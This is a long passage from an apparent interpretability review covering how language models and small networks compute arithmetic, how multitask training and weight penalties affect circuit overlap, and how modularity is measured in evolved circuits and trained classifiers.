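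Models trained from scratch on addition alone formed circular structure less reliably, and whether they did depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. When an answer spans several tokens of three digits each, every output token is a sum modulo 1,000, so the network must solve a modular problem and forms circles. When the whole answer fits in one token, other strategies also work, and the result varied with the optimiser. The circles in the previous section therefore seem to come more from the modular task than from the narrow training.

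### Neurons as rules of thumb

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion about how GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B add. It tested these two models, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It concluded that the models rely on many neurons that each apply a rule of thumb, rather than on a single algorithm, and that the correct answer wins because these neurons together raise its score the most.

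When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one of the neurons involved responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within certain limits. No neuron has to single out 158, as long as their combined effect gives it the highest score.

The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLPs involved, which accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on sums that it gets right. Within the MLPs of the model's second half, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the four circuits are partly separate. The researchers also drew up a list of rules by looking at activation patterns, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important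 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose, since the overlap between a neuron's strongest inputs and those covered by the rule only had to exceed 0.6.

Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the sums the rule covers by an average of 29%, from 95%, and reduced it less on other sums. The model still got many of the covered sums right because each sum draws on several rules, and because some neurons fail to respond to inputs their rule should cover. To explain the model's mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues compared the sums it got wrong with those it got right. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

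The mechanism also developed differently from the rotation circuit in the small modular addition network, which replaced memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000, and found that the final set of rules built up gradually. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, and they found no sign of an earlier method that the rules had replaced.

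Some of the disagreement with Kantamneni and Tegmark is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires whenever a sum ends in 3 can be described as following a rule of thumb or a wave with period 10. Neurons in the modular addition networks also respond to evenly spaced numbers, yet researchers describe those networks as running one algorithm. The range neurons are harder to describe as waves, because a response to results between 150 and 180 doesn't repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use waves but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

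### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They extracted features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and drew an attribution graph for 36 + 59. One path through the graph approximates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. A second path handles only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

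When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98. The approximate path still put the answer in the nineties, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model output 91. The two paths are therefore real and largely independent, but this account doesn't predict every detail.

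The researchers attribute the step that looks up pairs of digits to the architecture, although it may seem clumsy next to rotation. A standard neuron adds a contribution from each number before applying its nonlinear function, and fires if the total is positive. If a neuron fires for every pair that adds up to 5, its totals for (1, 4) and (2, 3) must both be positive. Those two totals contain the same four contributions as the totals for (1, 3) and (2, 4), so at least one of these must be positive too, and the neuron also fires for a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide. A narrowly trained network built from the same kind of neuron would face this constraint too.

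The analysis also shows that choosing a narrow set of inputs can make a model's connections much easier to interpret. When all of a model's features are included, interference weights obscure the meaningful connections. When the Anthropic researchers kept the same weights but included only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit sums, most of the connections had a clear arithmetic meaning.

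### Six months after August

Questions about months, weekdays and hours are closer to the modular task, because six months after August is (6 + 8) mod 12, or February. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it adds 6 and 8 as an ordinary decimal sum, gets 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not rotate August six places around the circle, as the modular addition network would suggest.

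The model's mistakes suggest this. Llama was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year as the starting month, but only 55% of the time when the count went past December. If it were adding on a circle, the step from December to January would be no harder than any other. Llama also did worse when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 than when asked about weekdays, months or hours.

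To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues used a trained form of activation patching. It searches for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity, such as the starting month, and copies only those from one prompt to another. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. With eight directions at the final token, this worked for 93% of test pairs just before the MLP in layer 18, but the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. This suggests that the MLP had merged the starting month into the answer. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain addition identified the same layer. The answer months did not reliably form a circle at the final token until layers 22 to 25, too late for the circle to have produced the sum.

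#### Swapping activations between tasks

Copying activations between tasks gave the most direct evidence. When the researchers copied the activations that carry the answer to "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, Llama tended to say February. For months, this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly by itself, and for weekdays and hours it worked at least 40% of the time.

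In the opposite direction, they copied activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to answer 14 and never became more likely to name a month. When they copied activations from two questions whose answer was March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, the model output 3 for the first and 15 for the second, so at layer 18 it had not yet converted the sum to a month.

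The swaps produced the expected number in just over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds unspecified because sums of months never reach 100. Llama gets some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October". For these questions, the swaps still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time, so in many cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

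Weekdays fit less well. The numbers that emerged from weekday questions were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

#### The 28 neurons

The model represents the intermediate sum with the decimal periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whether the question is about months, hours or plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of its MLP, whose outputs lie largely in the directions that carry the sum. Each neuron belongs to a group with a single period, and the group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that group's circle. If the question asks what time it is four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, and the period-5 arrow points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided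 by 5. The short periods help the model separate the correct answer from nearby ones. When the researchers switched off only the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

Sixteen of the 28 neurons met the same threshold for months, and fifteen did for weekdays. For hours, 26 neurons met it, 25 of them among the 28. The table gives the model's accuracy with these neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in the layer's MLP switched off instead. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers only questions that count forward by at most one full cycle.

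| Task | Unaltered model | Only the 28 left on in layer 18's MLP | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. They aren't the whole circuit, because both tests left all the other layers intact. The model must also have other ways to get part of the answer, since accuracy without the 28 remained well above chance. This helps explain why Nikankin and colleagues found 3,200 neurons for addition in a closely related model. They counted neurons in sixteen layers, including those that turn a finished sum into an output token, and used numbers up to 1,000.

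Llama's design also makes it easier to see how the model combines two inputs, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. Each MLP neuron in Llama computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. On questions about hours, one value mainly tracked the starting time and the other mainly tracked the number of hours to add in 17 of the 28 neurons. The angle-addition formulas require this kind of multiplication, though Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons implement them. On plain sums, both values responded to both numbers.

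The researchers also tried to set the sum directly. In questions about months, they used the wave directions they had found on plain addition and changed the angles to those of a different sum. For "four months after March", changing 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but only when they made the waves ten times their natural size, and it largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". Later layers probably use information about the sum that these waves don't capture. The swaps between tasks copied activations at their natural strength, so the need for amplification is evidence against the wave description more than against the finding that the model adds first and converts afterwards.

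#### A compact mechanism with a different algorithm

Although Llama learned from a huge range of text, this step of the computation is readable and uses only a small part of the layer. However, anyone who extrapolated from the modular addition network would have predicted the wrong algorithm, rotation modulo 12, and the circle of months would have seemed to confirm it. A plausible reason for the difference is that a language model already needs an adder for decimal sums and can reuse it, while a network trained only on modular addition has no other adder.

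Reuse also makes tidiness harder to judge. A months circuit made of neurons that also handle plain addition would score poorly on Li and Subramani's measure of specificity. But understanding one shared adder explains part of four tasks, and takes less work than studying four separate circuits. The evidence comes from a single model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the later layers convert 14 to February, so that half of the mechanism could be much less tidy.

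### Arithmetic parts on other text

In the forum exchange about narrow analysis, Chris Olah described his early attempt to understand arithmetic in language models by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He immediately saw interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations, but these failed when he returned to the full training distribution. The components he had linked to arithmetic also did other things, which were often their main function. Olah called the investigation very casual and gave no figures, so it can't show how common the problem is. He suspected that a good explanation exists but is deeply entangled with superposition.

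Feucht and colleagues tested their 28 neurons on reworded questions about deadlines, flights and due dates. With one new wording for weekdays, switching the neurons off reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%, so the result doesn't depend on a single template. But they report no test on general text, where the neurons might have other functions. The selection method wouldn't reveal these, because it ranks neurons by how much of their output goes into the directions for sums. A neuron that also responded to French verbs, for example, could pass every test in the study. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, also chose and tested their neurons on arithmetic prompts, so those neurons might have other functions too.

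The Anthropic researchers did look at wider text for the feature that stands for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had begun at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to work out the year 1995 from the volume number and the journal's age. Swapping in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. The feature kept its meaning in text that doesn't look like a sum. But it comes from a learned dictionary, and researchers train such dictionaries to separate meanings that share the same neurons. Its consistency on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that the 28 neurons are as consistent.

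## Small networks trained on several tasks at once

Small networks trained on several tasks allow a fairer comparison than the one between the modular addition network and Llama, because researchers can add or remove tasks without changing the architecture.

### Parity tasks that build on each other

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a task called compositional multitask sparse parity, in which some skills build on others. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. "Sparse" means that only a few of the input bits count. Each input starts with control bits, which indicate the subtasks to perform, followed by task bits. Every subtask has its own fixed set of task bits, and no two sets overlap. If one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of that subtask's bits. If several are on,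 it is the parity of all those subtasks' bits together. The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn which bits belong to which subtask.

Suppose there are three control bits and six task bits. Subtask A uses task bits 1 and 4, B uses 2 and 6, and C uses 3 and 5. In the string 101 110110, the first and third control bits are on, so the answer is the parity of the task bits used by A and C. Bits 1, 4 and 5 are 1 and bit 3 is 0. The number of 1s is odd, so the answer is 1. A network could also solve the subtasks first and combine the results. A gives 0, C gives 1, and the parity of 0 and 1 is 1.

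The second route is valuable because large parities are very hard to learn from examples. A guess at the relevant bits that misses only one predicts the answer no better than chance, so training gives little indication that the network is close. In the main experiment, each of four subtasks used 4 of 64 task bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose the 16 bits that matter when all four subtasks are combined.

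Michaud and colleagues first trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four simple subtasks and their combination. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the combination, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the combination alone. None learned it in two billion examples, even though the combination made up all of their training examples instead of a fifth.

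The likely explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded (16 of 40 when widened to match the deeper network's parameter count). But even these networks learned the combination faster than networks trained on it alone, so combining earlier results in a later layer can't fully explain the speedup. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, saw the same order of learning in a simpler case. Their network began to learn the parity of four bits only after it had mastered the parities of the two pairs. To check whether the third task came last merely because it was harder, they also ran a version in which it used four unrelated bits. They concluded that the dependence between tasks can itself cause the delay.

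Some narrow skills may therefore be impossible to study in a narrowly trained network. Researchers can only analyze how a network performs a skill if it has learned that skill, so the well-known single-task circuits all come from skills that a network can learn in isolation. It is unclear how often this matters outside toy tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text.

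### Two skills in one network

The same researchers used parity to test whether unrelated skills end up in separate neurons. They trained networks on six subtasks of three bits each, plus one task combining the first three subtasks and another combining the last three. Each combination and its subtasks form a skill tree. The two trees have no task bits in common, so the task doesn't require them to share neurons.

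The researchers then tried to cut each network down to the neurons it used for the first combination. They ablated each neuron to measure how much the loss on that combination changed, removed neurons starting with the least important, and trained the remaining network on it for another 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the combination from scratch, so any recovery means some of the original mechanism had survived.

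Some neurons mattered for subtasks in both trees. When the researchers removed as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first combination, they could often recover some accuracy on the second too. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for one skill reliably destroyed the other, as one would expect if the circuits were separate. An analysis of a single network could therefore have suggested either shared or separate circuits.

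Olah attributes overlap between circuits to a shortage of capacity. Michaud and colleagues suggest that circuits may also overlap because ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep each one in its own set of neurons. If so, a network could have enough capacity for separate circuits and still learn overlapping ones.

#### A penalty that empties neurons

To create such an incentive, they added a group-lasso penalty to the loss:

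R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias. The square root gives the group's overall size, and the penalty is the sum of these sizes. If two neurons have sizes 5 and 0, the penalty is 5. If both have size 3.54, the sum of squared weights is still 25, but the penalty rises to 7.07. Training therefore favours a few large neurons and many of size zero. A penalty on squared weights, which ordinary weight decay resembles, would be 25 in both cases.

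The researchers trained for 10,000 more steps on the first combination, with the penalty multiplied by 0.001. They could then prune the network much further, and couldn't recover the second combination at any level of pruning. But the extra training included no examples of the second combination, so the network lost that skill instead of moving it elsewhere. The experiment shows that one skill can fit into a compact circuit, but not that a network with both skills would keep them in separate circuits.

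Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, came closer to testing that by applying a penalty while a network was learning all its tasks. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It received two seven-bit inputs, a and b, and computed a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b), with a separate block of outputs for each rule. To find the circuit for a rule, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and kept the quarter that most affected that rule's output, leaving out any with almost no effect. They then removed the rest and measured accuracy.

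Without a weight penalty, the circuits contained about a quarter of the weights, mainly because of the cut-off the researchers chose, and didn't fully preserve the rules. With a strong penalty on the weights' absolute size, the circuits were much smaller and nearly as accurate as the whole network. Penalizing squared weights instead left larger, less accurate circuits. Shi and colleagues also computed a score that rises as each weight's influence concentrates on one rule. For the deepest block of hidden weights, the score was 0.883 with the strong penalty and 0.277 without a penalty. The rules still largely shared the first block.

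These circuits were still not exclusive. In runs that put extra emphasis on ab or a(a+b), a circuit preserved its own rule only 16 to 19 percentage points better than the other four rules on average. That gap probably understates the separation, because the researchers scored individual output bits, many of which a damaged network can get right by chance. The main comparison shows that changing the penalty can make a network more or less tidy even when the number of tasks stays at five.

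### Pruning a language model for Python

Michaud and colleagues also tried to extract a narrow skill, predicting the next token in Python code, from Llama-3.2-1B, a broadly pretrained model. Ablating every part would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each part's importance from the gradient of the loss, removed the parts with the lowest estimates and trained the remainder on Python. Reaching a given loss at a given size took much less data this way than training a small model from scratch. It also took less data than distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, so the pruned model must have kept something useful for Python.

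However, removing parts at random worked about as well after further training, although choosing parts by importance did less damage at first. In one test, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the residual stream. After 5,365 training steps, the model pruned by importance was back at the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. They concluded that the model doesn't seem to have distinct "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their method can identify.

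On a sample of Python code, the estimated effects of ablation tracked the true effects fairly well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for residual stream dimensions (0.05). Choosing dimensions by these estimates may therefore have been little better than choosing them at random. Thousands of steps of training could also have rebuilt a circuit that pruning had destroyed, a possibility the parity experiment ruled out by limiting retraining. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the results don't show whether other skills survived.

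### Grokking several operations together

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 300,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97. Some models learned x+y and xy, and others also learned x²+y². The operations shared all the layers, but each had its own output weights. Xu trained on half the number pairs and compared six weight decay settings, with three random starts for each.

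As in single-task grokking, networks never generalised without weight decay. All the networks trained with weight decay learned every operation, and they did so much sooner when the decay was stronger. The two-task networks took about 13,000 steps at the strongest setting and 98,000 at the weakest. Networks didn't always generalise on every operation at the same time. One three-task network generalised on multiplication at step 17,900, on the sum of squares at step 24,800 and on addition at step 30,500.

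To study how the solutions fit into the same weights, Xu saved each network repeatedly during training and found the main directions in which its weights had moved. He then tried to rebuild the final network from its starting weights plus movement along the first few directions. Accuracy stayed near chance until he included enough directions, then jumped. Depending on weight decay, two-task networks needed 5.0 to 8.3 directions, averaged over the random starts, and three-task networks needed 4.3 to 6.3. Networks trained with weaker decay generally needed more.

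Xu interprets this as several algorithms sharing a few overlapping directions, and calls it "parameter-space superposition". The term concerns how the weights changed during training, whereas Elhage and colleagues described superposition of features in activations. A network could have either property without the other, since two tasks can use the same weights and still represent their features at right angles.

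The count of directions is also weak evidence that the tasks share circuits. The total change from the starting weights to the final ones is a single vector, so one direction would be enough to rebuild the network exactly if it were the right one. The number needed depends on the path training took and on how precisely the weights must be reproduced. They had to be reproduced very precisely here, since making the total change 5% larger or smaller reduced accuracy to chance.

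Elsewhere in the paper, Xu argues instead that the tasks occupy separate subspaces, partly because their output weights are nearly at right angles. But each set of output weights contains 12,416 numbers, and two random sets of that size would typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. The cosines in the three-task networks stayed in that range throughout training. It remains open whether the solutions share neurons. A more direct test would be to switch off neurons one at a time and compare the damage to each operation, as Michaud and colleagues did for parity.

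The solutions were also hard to compress. Zeroing the smaller half of the weight changes reduced accuracy to chance, although these made up only 0.7% of the total squared change. This doesn't show that learning a second operation made the network messier than the single-task addition network, which could be summarised by ten wave directions. Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to keep, whereas Xu removed weight changes based only on their size.

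### Circuit size as tasks are added

None of these experiments adds tasks one by one to the same architecture and measures how large each task's circuit becomes. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) comes closest. It examines 46 small transformers trained on multi-digit addition, subtraction or both, and counts the nodes they use, where a node is usually an attention head or an MLP layer at one position in the text. All 27 accurate addition and mixed models contained the same set of basic steps, such as adding a pair of digits and working out whether it produces a carry.

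In a five-digit addition model, researchers ablated all but 48 of the 152 nodes, and the model kept 94% of its original accuracy. With a random set of 48 nodes, it kept none. One model trained on both addition and subtraction used 96 nodes, of which 61 served addition, 70 served subtractions with a positive answer and 53 served subtractions with a negative answer. These counts add up to 184, so the average node served almost two of the three kinds of question.

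The increase from 48 nodes to 61 is only weak evidence that the addition circuit grew when the model also had to subtract, because mixed models generally had three layers instead of two and each figure comes from a single model. The mixed model also started with 48 nodes copied from an addition model, which made it more likely that nodes would serve both operations, although this also happened in mixed models trained from scratch. The copied weights had to change during training. When Quirke and colleagues kept restoring them to their original values, the model became less accurate.

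They also found that ablating attention heads one at a time can miss parts of a circuit. In a six-digit mixed model, the nodes they had identified preserved only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and 37% on those with negative answers. Adding back about ten nodes raised both to at least 94%. The missing attention heads had overlapping functions, so ablating any one of them had almost no effect.

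Tasks can share nodes and still keep their information separate. One mixed model stored the digit to borrow along nearly the same direction for both kinds of subtraction (a cosine of about 0.9), but stored the carry for addition along a largely separate one (about 0.21). As in Li and Subramani's comparison of heads with neurons, how entangled the tasks look depends on which parts one counts.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) varied the number of tasks in a fixed architecture, but they counted possible explanations instead of measuring circuits. They trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each on one to six logic gates, which are rules such as AND that turn two bits into one. The networks were small enough for the researchers to search their subnetworks for ones that gave the right answers, and to list the ways to interpret each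 neuron as a gate. A network trained only on XOR, which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ, contained 85 perfect subnetworks, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each.

The number of explanations fell as the number of gates the networks learned rose to four, then showed no clear trend. It rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. An explanation of a narrowly trained network with spare capacity may therefore be easy to find but only one of many. The comparison across tasks excluded subnetworks that used 70% or more of the network's parts, so some of the decline could be due to circuits becoming too large to count. A second method, which started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching neurons, also found fewer explanations as the number of gates increased.

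*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of tasks. The researchers trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers or about orderings of a list. They then froze each network and tested how well a linear formula could use its activations to predict properties the network had not been trained on. For transformers trained on whole numbers, the share of variation explained rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. For orderings, it rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, but an untrained network already scored 0.215. A simpler kind of network showed no such trend on whole numbers. The transformer results lend some support to Hilton and colleagues' expectation that varied training produces more general features, but they don't measure the size or separateness of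 circuits, and people can't necessarily follow a property that a formula can extract.

Meng and colleagues trained every network for 20,000 steps, so a network with sixteen tasks got much less training on each task than a network with one. The choice of tasks also mattered. After twenty examples of subtracting 1 from a number, a transformer that had trained on eight other tasks got 72% of new cases right, compared with 0.3% for one that had trained on four. The larger set included adding 1, and accuracy fell to 17% without it. With all sixteen tasks, accuracy was 21%, or 36% after twice as much training.

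## Modularity under one goal and under many

In several experiments, networks became more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups, as tasks were added, but mainly when the tasks could be broken down into the same smaller problems. If learning more tasks tangled a network's circuits together, modularity should have fallen.

### Two scores for modularity

Both common scores treat a network as a set of nodes joined by links, and judge a proposed division of the nodes into groups. Newman and Girvan's Q compares the links inside each group with the number expected if the links were placed at random:

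Q = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

L is the total number of links, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the sum of the link counts of the group's nodes. Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links. If each triangle is a group, lₛ is 3 and dₛ is 7 for both, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If the two nodes at the ends of the joining link swap groups, only one link remains inside each group and Q falls to −0.21.

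The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much of each group's connection leads out of it:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the links that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total link weight at each node, summed over the group's nodes. A low n-cut means high modularity. The two triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, and the division with the swapped nodes has one of 1.43. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to neural networks, using the absolute size of each weight as the strength of the link and dividing the neurons into 12 groups. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of a typical group's connection weight that leads outside it.

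Neither score means much without a baseline, because a search for the best division finds a fairly good one in almost any network. Six nodes in a ring have no natural groups, yet cutting the ring in half gives a Q of 0.17. In a neural network, a few large weights can also produce a good score regardless of how training arranged them. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and compared each trained network with 50 shuffled copies of itself. On handwritten digits, networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights were less modular than random arrangements of the same weights. The penalty lowered the average n-cut, where lower means more modular, from 10.02 to 9.06, but shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 6.50.

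### Circuits evolved for changing goals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used simulated evolution to study why biological networks are often modular. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. In one condition, the goal was always to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z). In another, the goal switched every 20 generations between this formula and a version with OR in place of AND. Both versions have the same two subgoals, x XOR y and w XOR z.

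*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) compares a circuit evolved for a fixed goal with one evolved for changing goals. The fixed-goal circuit is smaller, with 10 gates, but has no separate parts. The other has 11 gates, arranged as two XOR modules and a third module that combines their outputs with AND or OR. Kashtan and colleagues add that designs evolved for fixed goals are usually hard to understand intuitively. Non-modular solutions are far more numerous and often slightly better, so evolution tends to drift towards them even from a modular starting point.

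To explain the effect, they built a model small enough to solve by hand. Its "circuit" is a table of four numbers that turns two inputs into two outputs. Fitness depends on how close the outputs are to the target, minus a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of the four numbers, as in weight decay. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). A modular circuit copies each input to its own output and has a sum of squares of 2. A circuit that sets each output to the average of the two inputs also meets the goal, but its sum of squares is only 1, so evolution favours this non-modular circuit.

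Goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The circuit that averages the inputs outputs (0, 0), so it fails. Only the modular circuit meets both goals exactly, and evolution settles close to it when the goals alternate. If the goals stop alternating, modularity disappears again.

When the goals alternate very quickly, evolution in effect maximises average fitness over both. Training on a mixture of tasks also optimises an average, so the argument could apply to multitask training. However, a single goal that contained both examples would have the same effect in this model, so the model is as much evidence for the effect of varied examples as for the effect of multiple tasks. The logic circuits are better evidence that changing the goal matters.

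#### When the effect fails

For modules to evolve under changing goals, the subgoals must stay the same. When Kashtan and Alon's group switched between random goals with no shared parts, evolution usually made little progress and produced no modules. When the goals shared subgoals, evolution reached its goal faster than under a fixed goal, and the advantage was greatest for hard goals.

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that changing goals produce modularity only at certain rates of change, and don't produce it in some types of network. A penalty on connections produced modularity in a wider range of environments.

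Ellefsen and colleagues tested such a cost on simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Summer and winter had different foods, and the seasons alternated, so an animal did best if it remembered the summer foods through the winter. The researchers ran evolution 100 times with a cost for each connection and 100 times without. Networks that evolved with the cost were more modular, learned faster and forgot less. Both sets of networks faced the same seasons, so the additional modularity came from the cost and not from having two skills to learn. The weight penalties that separated skills in small multitask networks also suggest that penalizing connections increases modularity.

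### Image classifiers and their shuffled copies

Most modern networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at each step and needn't favour the same designs as evolution. Experiments by Filan and colleagues help show what changes modularity in these networks. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then continued training while gradually removing 90% of the weights. The table gives average n-cuts after this pruning for networks trained without dropout or a weight penalty. Lower scores mean greater modularity.

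| Training data | Trained networks | Shuffled copies | Networks more modular than all their copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, too many to memorise | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, memorised | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Two images of the same digit | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Two digits to add modulo 10 | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| 512 polynomials | 8.01 | 9.30 | 5 of 5 |

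Networks trained only to recognise digits were reliably more modular than their shuffled copies, but only slightly. About 74% of a typical group's connection weight led outside the group, compared with 77% in the copies, so even the trained networks were not very modular.

The rows with two digits test whether a task with independent parts makes a network more modular. Each image contained two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits could differ and the network had to add them modulo 10, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. The difference between the trained networks and their copies was about six times as large in the second version. When pictures of clothing replaced the digits, the difference was only slightly larger in the second version.

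The polynomial networks received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 sums of terms such as x² and x²y. Each term appeared in half of the sums, so a network could compute it once and use it for 256 outputs. This task is the closest to Kashtan and Alon's changing goals, since its many goals were built from the same subgoals. The polynomial networks differed most from their copies, but they also had far more outputs and fewer inputs than the image networks, so the shared terms may not explain the full size of the difference.

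Merely mixing two kinds of input had no such effect. Filan and colleagues combined the digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Networks trained on digits alone scored 8.88, and those trained on lines alone scored 7.36. Networks trained on both scored 7.96 if the datasets shared output classes and 8.26 if each had its own. If separate regions of the network had handled the two kinds of image, these scores should have been lower than the score for either dataset alone. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the researchers compared raw scores without shuffled copies, and they acknowledge that the line images are artificial.

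The results on memorised images suggest that modularity is not a reliable sign of a readable network. Networks that memorised 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, where there was no rule to learn, were about as modular as networks that recognised digits. Modularity grew as the networks learned to fit their data, whether or not the data contained anything general.

Architecture and training settings also affected the result. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, were mostly no more modular than their copies. Six larger image networks, trained by other researchers on the much more varied photographs in ImageNet, were each more modular than at least 99 of their 100 copies. The difference was again often slight, with ResNet-50 scoring 4.13 and its copies averaging 4.19. These networks also differed in size and design, so it's unclear whether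 the varied photographs made them more modular.

### Recurrent networks with 1, 2 and 15 tasks

Scores based on weights don't show what a group of neurons does. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo first worked out how networks performed their tasks, then looked for the neurons responsible. They used recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step as input arrives. In one task, the network received a direction and had to remember it after it disappeared, then respond in the same direction. In the "anti" version, it had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input identified the current task.

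The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that don't change while the input is constant. In a network trained only on the first task, the fixed points for the memory stage formed a ring, and each position on it stored one direction. During the wait, the position on the ring didn't affect the network's output. The signal to respond rotated the ring so that the position did affect the output. The same ring held the memory and produced the answer. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable piece of this kind a dynamical motif.

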